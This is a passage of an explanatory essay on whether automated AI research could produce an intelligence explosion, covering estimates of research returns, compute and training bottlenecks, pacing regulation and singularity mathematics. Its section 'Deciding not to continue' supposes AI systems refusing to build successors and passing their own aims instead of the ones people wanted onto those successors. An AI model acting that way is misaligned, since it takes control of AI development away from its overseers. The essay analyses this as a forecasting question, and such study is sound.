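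More practically, *r* can also be read as the number of times software doubles in quality each time the total research ever done on it doubles. In the imaginary laboratory, *r* is about 0.6 when progress slows and about 1.7 when it accelerates. For chips, the figures above give a value of about 5. Forethought cites estimates of 5 for graphics chips and 7 for computing hardware in general, though it warns that both may be somewhat too high. So a field can be far above the threshold even if its ideas are famously getting harder to find.

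### Estimates for AI software

Nobody has observed a fully automated laboratory, so estimates of *r* come from research by people. If research effort and software quality both grow at steady rates, *r* is the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, Forethought cites a study of many kinds of algorithm in which the median improvement was 28% a year. The numbers of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which gives an *r* of 4. Eth and Davidson treat this figure with particular caution, since most programmers don't invent algorithms.

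Eth and Davidson collected more careful estimates that the research group Epoch AI had made for particular fields. The central values were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best use of limited resources), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Image recognition was the most relevant to modern AI, and its 90% interval ran from 0.8 to 2.4.

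Eth and Davidson raised these figures to a best guess of between 1 and 4, to account for progress the figures leave out, including new capabilities and the improvements developers make after the main training run. The researchers behind the historical data also had more compute every year, which a software-driven explosion would not, so Eth and Davidson then lowered their estimate to between 0.5 and 2, a range with the threshold in the middle.

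Ho and Whitfill (2025) made new estimates of *r* for three fields in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*. They measured research effort by the number of published papers and compared its growth with earlier estimates of how quickly software had improved. Their central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Language models have the highest, at 1.89, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields extend below 1, running from 0.73 to 2.09 in computer vision and from 0.38 to 2.71 in reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error.

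They also tried a method that doesn't depend on papers. From late 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at about 0.85, while the efficiency of training language models improved at about 1.1. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for two-thirds of the research input. If labour accounts for the rest, then:

*r* = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

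Two reasonable ways of measuring research effort give values of 1.89 and 0.96 for language models, on either side of the threshold of 1. The evidence leans towards values above 1, but not strongly enough to rule out a slowdown.

### From 17 months to infinity

Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen if the central estimates based on papers still held after full automation. Averaged across the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of the software's quality multiplies its percentage growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling then takes 76% as long.

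For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software progress alone takes to double the efficiency of training. The second doubling takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks. Together, the nine take:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, progress is a little more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

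If the doublings keep shrinking in this way, an infinite number of them fit into 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 19 months. The equation therefore gives software of infinite quality less than two months after the tenfold speed-up, which is impossible, so the equation must fail before then. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, chips run at a finite speed, and each generation of AI takes time to build. Even without these delays, *r* would drop below 1 as software approached the limits of what a fixed stock of chips can do. The calculation can't show how early the equation would fail, which might be in month 18, after an enormous acceleration, or in month 6.

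Ho and Whitfill also doubt that the equation applies to such rapid growth. Economists developed it for whole economies, in which the number of researchers rises by a few percent a year, whereas full automation could multiply research labour by orders of magnitude in a few years. Philip Trammell has proposed an alternative in which the current quality of the software limits how much a sudden increase in labour can achieve. This alternative is more realistic but harder to fit to data.

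A λ of 1.40 is also hard to believe, because it would mean that doubling the number of researchers made progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they never got in one another's way. Ho and Whitfill admit that values above 1 are unrealistic. Their data can't separate λ from β very well, but they hope the ratio between the two is more reliable. If the ratio stays the same and λ falls to 1, β falls to 0.72, and the result changes little except that the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

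The assumed starting pace could instead be too slow. Software now doubles every 4.5 months with people still doing much of the research, and full automation could add a great deal of labour at once. Eth and Davidson roughly estimate that the first doubling might take a month or two. Later doublings would shorten in proportion, so if the first took one month, a further tenfold speed-up would take less than four months.

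### What could bias the estimates

The largest problem with these estimates is that compute grew alongside research labour throughout the period they draw on, so some of the apparent progress in software may have depended on bigger computers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* describes a study by Hans Gundlach and co-authors, who retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 for everything else.

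An automated workforce with a fixed stock of chips would start with the gains that people had already made at that scale. But it could not look for easy improvements at a larger scale, as people repeatedly did. This is a good reason to think that *r* would be lower in a software-driven explosion than it has been historically.

A fixed supply of compute might also leave researchers unable to run enough experiments. Ho and Whitfill calculate that a simple adjustment for this would cut *r* to a third of its value, which puts all their estimates below 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got conflicting answers about how severe the shortage would be from two versions of their model.

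Counts of papers or authors are a poor measure of research labour. Language models, for example, use residual connections, which make very deep networks easier to train and owe a great deal to work in computer vision. A count of language papers leaves out that work. This distorts *r* only if the missing labour grew at a different rate from the labour counted. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI also leave out the university research that the company draws on. That research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI has, so including it would lower the growth of total effort and raise *r*, perhaps from 0.96 to above 1.

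Software quality is even harder to measure than the labour that goes into software, because it includes both efficiency and capability. Forethought's example of an efficiency gain is the change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly made similar results cheaper. The change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 brought new abilities.

Most of the estimates for AI measure how much compute it takes to train a system to a given standard, not how much it takes to run one, and nobody knows whether *r* is the same for both. More efficient training produces better researchers rather than more of them, which brings back the problem of how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth.

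The standard model avoids that problem by counting only efficiency, so Ord says it describes a "labour explosion", in which the workers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the machines could also work on their own intelligence whenever that was more useful. Ho and Whitfill are less sure whether including intelligence would raise or lower *r*, because intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, and using it to measure progress would lower *r*.

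More data of the same kind would not remove these problems, since nobody can rerun the last ten years with compute held fixed. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments instead. A company could give its researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each discovered. Researchers could also test how much software progress came from better training data.

### First-year students and Alec Radford

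Karthik Tadepalli objects to treating research labour as a single quantity. If it were one, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, along with the idea that enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one.

His model divides AI research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work each unit of compute does on those tasks. People do the remaining tasks. The tasks depend on one another, so a surplus of good code can't fully make up for a shortage of good ideas.

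In this model, an explosion requires returns above 1 for both efficiency and capability, and the lower of the two determines how quickly progress accelerates. If AI becomes more efficient but takes over new tasks too slowly, the tasks that only people can do hold up the rest. If it takes over new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more of the work, and each task gets a smaller share of them.

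Tadepalli estimates both from growth rates:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

Here σ (sigma) measures how easily extra work on one task can replace work on another. It lies between 0 and 1, and Tadepalli uses 0.61. The higher σ is, the less it matters that people still have to do some of the tasks.

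He estimates that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, a continuous growth rate of 0.92. Research effort, measured by the research staff of AI companies, grows about 2.4-fold a year, a rate of 0.86. Dividing the first rate by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07. A fall of about 6% would bring them down to the threshold.

Capability is harder to estimate, because AI companies don't publish a full list of their research tasks showing how far each is automated. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead. The time horizons of the leading models have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. He infers from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He estimates the capability returns at 3.45.

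This figure depends on how well METR's tests represent real research. Even a large overestimate of the time horizon would not by itself change the figure, because the calculation uses only the horizon's growth rate. But if the horizon for real research grew less than a third as fast as on the tests, the capability returns would fall below 1. That is plausible, given how slowly the companies' internal figures rose in Naam's comparison.

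To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times, drawing inputs at random from the range of published estimates. Both conditions held in 49% of the runs. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on which estimates he included and how he weighted them. The more reliable finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the runs.

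Tadepalli's sources give estimates of efficiency growth ranging from about 9% a year, in Gundlach's scale-independent estimate, to more than 200%, in a study of falling prices. An explosion occurred in 85% of the runs in the top fifth for efficiency growth and in none of those in the bottom fifth. Learning this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for learning all the other inputs together.

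The objection about first-year students is strong against anyone who expects today's AI systems to make up for their weaknesses through numbers. It is weaker against Chan and colleagues' calculation, which begins after full automation, when every copy can do the work of an expert. The added workers are then more like extra Radfords than extra students. But the objection still applies to their assumption that a more capable system is worth proportionately more researchers.

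Tadepalli's objection also applies in part to his own model. Within each task, he treats doing the work better as equivalent to doing more of it. A machine that chose research directions far better than Radford would count only as choosing them more efficiently. This leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement, so the model may understate the chances of an explosion. It also never reaches full automation, because some tasks always remain for people.

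If people had no tasks left, capability in Tadepalli's sense could no longer hold research back, and the outcome would depend on efficiency. His efficiency returns are the same kind of ratio as *r*, and the difference between his 1.07 and the 1.39 implied by Chan and colleagues' averages matters much more than it looks. An *r* just above 1 is enough for progress to accelerate in the equation, but not for a rapid explosion. With an *r* of 1.07, a λ of 1 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, progress would take more than seven years to become ten times as fast. By then the software would have to double about fifty times, a roughly quadrillionfold improvement, and physical limits might well stop it first.

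Software progress can still be rapid for a short time when *r* is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider an *r* of 0.7 with a first doubling that takes one month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet the software still doubles five times in about ten months. At the pace they estimated for early 2025, one doubling every six months, that would have taken two and a half years. But if the first doubling took 4.5 months, the software would double only twice in nearly eleven months, slightly faster than the early 2025 pace. Over the first year, the initial jump in research speed could therefore matter more than whether *r* is a little above or below 1.

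## What could hold machine research back: computing power, training time and human choice

A company that automated its research tomorrow would gain millions of artificial researchers, but they would have to run on the chips it already had. They would also need those chips to test their ideas and train the next system. Even if *r* is above 1, a shortage of chips could keep progress from accelerating.

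### Can thinking replace experiments?

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to describe how well one input can replace another. Suppose wages double relative to the price of machinery. If a farm responds by using four times as much machinery per worker, its elasticity is 2, because 2² = 4. If it uses only 41% more, its elasticity is 0.5. A taxi firm needs one driver in each car whatever drivers cost, so its elasticity is 0. If it has a hundred cars, a thousand drivers are no more use to it than a hundred. When a firm adds workers to a fixed stock of machines, its output can keep rising if the elasticity is above 1 but levels off if it is below 1.

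Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour in AI research. Their data had 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their first version, they compared research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies used far more of it per person. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, so a doubling of relative wages went with about six times as much compute per employee. If that is right, compute and labour can replace each other fairly easily.

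The second version counts experiments instead of raw compute. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may have to test it at close to full size. If a company's research compute and its largest training run both grow tenfold, it can run no more full-size tests than before. On this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to staff, yet the share of spending that went on wages fell. It should have risen if people could replace experiments. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and an elasticity of 0 would put AI research in the same position as the taxi firm.

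The two versions lead to opposite conclusions. With an elasticity above 1, a software-driven explosion requires only that *r* is above 1. With an elasticity below 1, it also requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion by themselves. More efficient software doesn't help either, since it raises the effective compute for experiments and for the largest training runs in the same proportion.

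Both estimates depend on weak data. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments, although the second estimate depends on how that number changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio had stayed the same for ten years, but it could overturn either result if the true ratio had changed. Another way of calculating the price of compute also lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the dividing line, although Whitfill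 and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar.

A shortage of chips would prevent even a short explosion only if the elasticity were well below 1. Suppose compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimated, and the number of researchers grows without limit. In the first version of the model, total effort could rise nearly thirtyfold before levelling off if the elasticity were 0.89. It could rise by only half if the elasticity were 0.5, and not at all if it were 0.

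One reply is that researchers don't need to test everything at full size. If they can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already use very small models to predict some results, and that more research could plausibly improve these predictions. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed gain doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, because it increases the number of experiments only once. Sustained acceleration would require the predictions to keep improving, so that ever smaller experiments were enough. A single large gain could still produce a burst of progress.

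Compute might also limit what better algorithms can achieve. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of two numbers, the quality of the algorithms and the compute itself. With 100 units of compute, raising the quality of the algorithms from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising quality above 100 does not increase capability unless compute also increases.

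Past progress partly fits this picture, since many of the largest gains came from algorithms that work best at large scale. But the appendix suggests that researchers may have found such algorithms because they expected to have more compute each year. If compute were fixed, they would have reason to look for methods that suit smaller training runs, as university laboratories do now. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such methods exist.

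### Tasks that people still have to do

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on a field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold up the rest. Those tasks hold research back much less if extra work on the automated ones can partly make up for them. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli derives a formula for the limit on research effort when AI labour is unlimited:

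maximum research effort = number of people × (share of tasks only people can do)^(−1/(1 − σ))

With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ), research effort is limited to almost six times its original level when AI can do half the tasks, and to about 370 times when it can do 90%. If σ were 0, the limits would be two and ten times. A company would need a great deal of AI labour to get near the higher limits, but an explosion wouldn't necessarily be prevented if people still had to do a tenth of the work.

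AI may also improve some parts of an AI system much more than others. If AI can improve only a process that accounts for half the cost of training, then even making that process free would only halve the total cost. Some parts are also close to their limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the likely result "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the neglected parts hold it back.

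Improvements in other fields could ease some of these limits. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these two feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns.

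Suppose, for example, that a 10% improvement in either software or chips speeds up research in its own field by 7% and in the other field by 4%. Neither field could sustain an acceleration alone, because a 10% improvement would speed up its own research by only 7%. But if both improve by 10%, research in each becomes 11% faster, and progress accelerates.

In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that full automation of software research, together with 5% automation in other sectors, leads to a mathematical singularity within six years. This is slower than the software-driven explosion Chan and colleagues describe, but it doesn't require a fixed stock of chips to be enough. Davidson and colleagues also find that tasks still left to people don't change the result if automation advances quickly enough. That is a big assumption, and Chan and colleagues point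 out that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will slow the rest.

### A threshold of 15%

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, asks how close current systems are to a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning one that needs no extra people or chips. It rearranges the condition for one into a product of three numbers:

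return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The paper estimates the return to research in much the same way as *r* and puts it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which each doubling of efficiency adds about four and a half points to a model's score. That makes the third number about 6.5 on the paper's scale, so the middle number must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

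To reach the threshold, each extra point on the index has to increase research effort by at least 15%. At that rate, doubling efficiency roughly doubles research effort, which is what the next doubling requires. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

The paper makes a rough comparison using the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Early in that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, since 1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4. A rate of 15% a point would have required a reported gain of more than ninefold.

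The true figure is probably below 9%. Cunningham and co-authors think the engineers overestimated their gains, and total research effort rises by less than the engineers' productivity because it also depends on compute. But 9% is an average, and the gains seem to be growing. If the first eight points had made engineers only 20% more productive and the last eight had brought the rest of the fourfold gain, each of the later points would have added about 16%, which is above the threshold.

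The threshold is no more certain. One estimate the paper cites puts efficiency growth at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a gain of 9% a point would exceed it. With growth of 1.5-fold a year, an estimate for small models, the threshold would rise to more than 40%. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may also be growing faster than before. That would raise the threshold unless efficiency is growing faster too. The paper's conclusion that AI has not reached a self-sustaining acceleration but might do so soon is reasonable, but it depends on numbers that only the companies can supply.

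### Putting millions of researchers to work

The standard equation for research allows progress to become arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work at the same time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. A factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers join its design team. The engineers have to identify, install and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds.

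Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology", meaning whatever lets people or machines divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. One example is Anthropic's system for running teams of AI agents on a single project. Progress then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of using them all at once.

Suppose that each doubling in software quality doubles the number of AI researchers, while keeping progress steady requires only 60% more research effort per doubling. If the number of researchers who can usefully work together also doubles, progress accelerates as the standard equation predicts. If that number rises by 80%, progress still accelerates, but more slowly. If it rises by 60%, automation may speed up progress at first, but the pace then stays constant.

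AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with everything the others know about a project, and copies can share code and results without years of training. Trammell expects a large but one-time gain from this. Copies of one model also tend to have the same blind spots, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr did. Extra chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but each experiment gets shorter only with faster chips or better methods.

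Trammell still thinks automated research would probably lead to an explosion, but he objects to forecasts of its timing that count only the researchers. An experiment could provide some of the missing evidence by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and the same amount of time, to find out when extra agents stop helping.

### Training time and data

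Each new system needs a training run, which can take three months or more. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that retraining would slow an explosion without stopping it, because companies can use better algorithms to shorten training as well as to improve the model. If algorithms became four times as efficient, for example, a company could halve the length of its next run and still train a model with twice the effective compute.

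In the note's simple model, retraining would make an explosion take about three times as long if the first training run lasted 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasted 30. Unless the other assumptions were very extreme, the explosion would last more than ten months in the first case and more than seven in the second. Forethought describes the note as rough, but a delay of several months would matter a great deal to anyone trying to respond. Companies could avoid part of the delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far that can go.

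Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. People may also struggle to provide useful examples for a machine that outperforms them. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that AI would then have to produce better data than any that exists, and that this would slow progress. But it argues that AI can already produce data of superhuman quality through reinforcement learning (trial and error).

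Automated research works best when a computer can check each attempt quickly and cheaply, as it often can in AI research. In biology, AI agents might have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore describes a narrow acceleration as more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI could improve rapidly at designing algorithms, writing software and proving theorems while advancing slowly in fields where results are slower or harder to check.

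Such an explosion would not produce superintelligence while other fields lagged behind. But it might not stay narrow. According to the paper, a system built to improve algorithms might discover one that learns from far fewer examples, which would reduce the need for slow and expensive data in those fields.

### Deciding not to continue

Machines that could improve themselves might not do so, a possibility Chalmers calls a motivational defeater. People might design machines that are disinclined to create successors, or the machines might conclude that successors are not in their interests.

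A machine with its own aims would have good reason to hesitate before building a more capable successor. People worry that they can't verify the aims of a machine more capable than they are, and the machine would face the same problem with its successor. A successor with different aims might work against the first machine's, so a careful machine might decline to build one whose aims it couldn't verify.

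The possibility that a machine would refuse to build a successor whose aims it couldn't check is a weak safeguard. The machine might be better than people at checking those aims, or it might take steps small enough to check. It might also have no settled aims and build whatever its developers requested. If it did refuse, its developers could train another that complied. A machine that could control its successor's aims might pass on its own instead of the ones people wanted. Chan and colleagues warn that a system with the wrong aims could "poison" the development of the systems that follow it.

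People can also decide to slow down. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause but calls for legislation that includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

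A fixed wait slows progress most when progress is fastest. A 90-day wait would extend a four-month generation to seven months, and a one-month generation to four. But the older model could continue the research in the meantime, so the company would lose only the extra help the new one would have given. A company might also avoid the wait by releasing a series of improvements, each too small to count as a much stronger model. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could limit how much capabilities may increase within a given period, which would close this loophole if anyone could measure capabilities well enough.

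Competition works against all these measures. If AI were advancing at ten times today's pace, a company that waited 90 days while its rivals carried on would fall behind by about two and a half years of progress at today's rate. A company might therefore support a rule that applied to everyone and still refuse to wait alone. Governments would likewise worry about falling behind other countries.

Rules also create risks. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed law could let a government slow every company except one it favoured. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would benefit the companies they were supposed to restrain.

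Some restraint comes from people who have no say in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Fewer data centres would slow any intelligence explosion that needed more chips, but would do less to stop one that ran on existing chips. To control the pace of a software-driven explosion, inspectors would have to know what those chips were being used for. Chan and colleagues propose closer oversight of data centres that run automated research, with procedures for pausing particular jobs. They also propose tools for checking that companies and countries keep any agreement they make.

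## When would accelerating progress be a singularity?

Training runs, experiments and compulsory waits all delay the next AI system. These delays also affect whether AI progress could become a singularity in the mathematical sense, meaning growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. Progress can get faster every year forever without reaching infinity at any finite date.

Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings of the term and remarks that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible. He also regrets that the word "singularity" has led some readers to assume that a technological singularity requires a mathematical one, and so to dismiss it as physically impossible. The mathematics still matters because many forecasts of an intelligence explosion use equations that go to infinity, and people need to know how far to trust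 those equations before that point.

### The growth exponent

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the standard research equation comes down to:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*p*

Here *k* sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent, *p*, measures how strongly better software (a higher *A*) speeds up further improvement. If *p* is above 0, software improves faster as it gets better, so progress accelerates in the everyday sense.

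Each doubling takes 2^(1 − *p*) times as long as the one before. If *p* is 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last, even though the software gains more every year than it did the year before. If *p* is 1, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. If *p* is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last. When the first takes a year, the next take six months, three months and so on, and infinitely many fit into two years.

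Any value of *p* above 1 leads to infinity in a finite time, though it may take much longer. If the first doubling takes a year and *p* is 1.01, infinity arrives after about 145 years. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), shows that the date recedes as *p* approaches 1 and disappears only when *p* is exactly 1.

The returns to research effort, *r*, are above 1 exactly when *p* is, though their values otherwise differ. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, for example, *r* is 2 and *p* is 1.5. Every estimate of *r* above 1 therefore implies a singularity if the equation holds for ever. Even Tadepalli's 1.07, with a λ of 1 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, gives infinite software after about eight and a half years.

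### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

The equation allows nothing between exponential growth and infinity at a finite date. Ord points out that this is only a consequence of its form, since the speed of progress doesn't have to be a power of *A*. His main counterexample is:

d*A*/d*t* = *A* × log *A*

The percentage growth rate is now log *A*, which keeps rising, so *A* eventually overtakes any exponential. But each doubling of *A* adds only the same fixed amount to log *A*. The second doubling therefore takes roughly half as long as the first, the third a third as long and the fourth a quarter as long. If the first takes a year, the total is about:

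1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … years

In this series, the time per doubling shrinks towards zero, but the total time grows without limit. The first 11 doublings take about three years, the first 83 about five and the first 12,367 about ten. The software would become extremely good, but its quality would be finite on every date.

This kind of growth could occur if AI researchers helped one another only a little. In Ord's example, *A* is the number of AI researchers, and each researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number.

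Kurzweil preferred almost the same equation. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he notes that any exponent above 1 leads to a singularity, and objects that infinite knowledge is "hard to imagine" when matter and energy are apparently finite. He supports the logarithm by comparison with the internet, which becomes more valuable to each user when the number of users doubles, but not twice as valuable. If its value to each user rises with the logarithm of the number of users, *n*, its total value is proportional to *n* log *n*.

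The objection to infinity doesn't give much support to *A* log *A*. More than 12,000 doublings in ten years are also impossible, so that equation must fail too. Neither failure shows which equation would fit the early years better. Some economists have rejected exponents above 1 on grounds like Kurzweil's, by requiring that knowledge stay finite at every future date. Sandberg replies that a simplified model doesn't have to hold for ever. One with a singularity can describe growth accurately until something it leaves out becomes dominant.

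Kurzweil also reached a double exponential by assuming that the resources people devote to computing grow exponentially at their own steady rate. Sandberg questions this assumption. If better technology made the economy richer, and a richer economy bought more computers, this feedback would restore the singularity. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm would too. Ord accepts, however, that diminishing returns could easily push growth below this narrow range. If AI research improved continuously, *A* log *A* would have little practical importance.

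### Progress in rounds

In these equations, every tiny gain in software instantly helps with the next one. But real research proceeds in rounds. A model helps to design a better model, which contributes nothing until it has finished training. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. An agent can redesign the software around it in seconds, a better method for the main training run takes months, and a new chipmaking technology can take decades.

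Improving in rounds gives very different results from improving continuously. Suppose that *A* starts at 1, *p* is 2 and *k* is 1 per year. With continuous improvement, *A* becomes infinite after one year. If a company instead applies the same rule once a year, adding *A*² to *A* at the end of each round, *A* goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is much faster than exponential growth, but *A* never becomes infinite.

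Ord works out what it would take to reach infinity by a given date:

1. A finite number of finite gains adds up to a finite total. So infinitely many rounds have to finish before that date.
2. Infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time only if they shorten quickly enough. Rounds of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, all fit into one year. Rounds of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 of a year, and so on, never fit into any fixed period.
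3. The gains have to add up without limit. A gain of 1 in every round is enough, and so are gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on are not, because they never total more than 1.

Ord proves that growth in rounds has a singularity if and only if the rounds shorten quickly enough and the gains add up without limit. Far exceeding one requirement can't make up for narrowly missing the other. In one of his examples, each round multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. Starting from 1, *A* goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and then to a number with 620 digits. There is still no singularity if the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3 of a year and so on.

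In his opposite example, the gains shrink from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3 and so on, but the *n*th round lasts 1/*n*^1.01 of a year, which is slightly shorter than 1/*n*. That difference is enough for *A* to reach infinity, though only after about a hundred years.

So if rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, no gain per round, however large, produces a singularity. Some minimum almost certainly exists, because chips take time to calculate and signals take time to travel, so Ord's result comes close to ruling out a literal singularity. But whether the minimum was one second or one year would matter a great deal to people living through an intelligence explosion.

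### Solomonoff's example with a time limit

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985) modelled what would happen when machines joined the work of improving computers. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years while only people did the research. He reasoned that it would halve in two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. His equations reach infinity after 4.6, 11.1 or 21.5 years, depending on how much people spend on the machines.

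Ord uses a simpler version of the model. AI does the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling in speed takes two years. The AI researchers now think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

If no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because it takes that long to make and install new chips, then by year 4 the computers are only 32 times as fast as at the start.

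| Time since the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 years | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3 years 6 months | 8 times | 8 times |
| 3 years 9 months | 16 times | 16 times |
| 4 years | infinite | 32 times |
| 5 years | no value | 512 times |

The two cases look the same for the first three years and nine months. After that, the computers with the minimum keep doubling in speed four times a year. This 16-fold annual growth is extraordinary, but it is still exponential.

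Moravec (1999) showed in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that Solomonoff's argument doesn't need speeds to double in every round. He assumes that each computer's power and the number of computers both rise in proportion to the world's knowledge. Doubling the knowledge then quadruples total computing power, which is enough for a singularity. If total computing power only doubled, growth would be exponential instead.

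A singularity would occur if the *n*th generation of machines were *n*² times as fast as the first. The rounds would then last 1, 1/4, 1/9 of a year and so on, and together they would take about 1.64 years. If the *n*th generation were only *n* times as fast, the rounds would last 1, 1/2, 1/3 of a year and so on, and their total would grow without limit. Moravec's refinement makes a singularity much easier to reach in theory, but a minimum of three months per round would prevent this version too.

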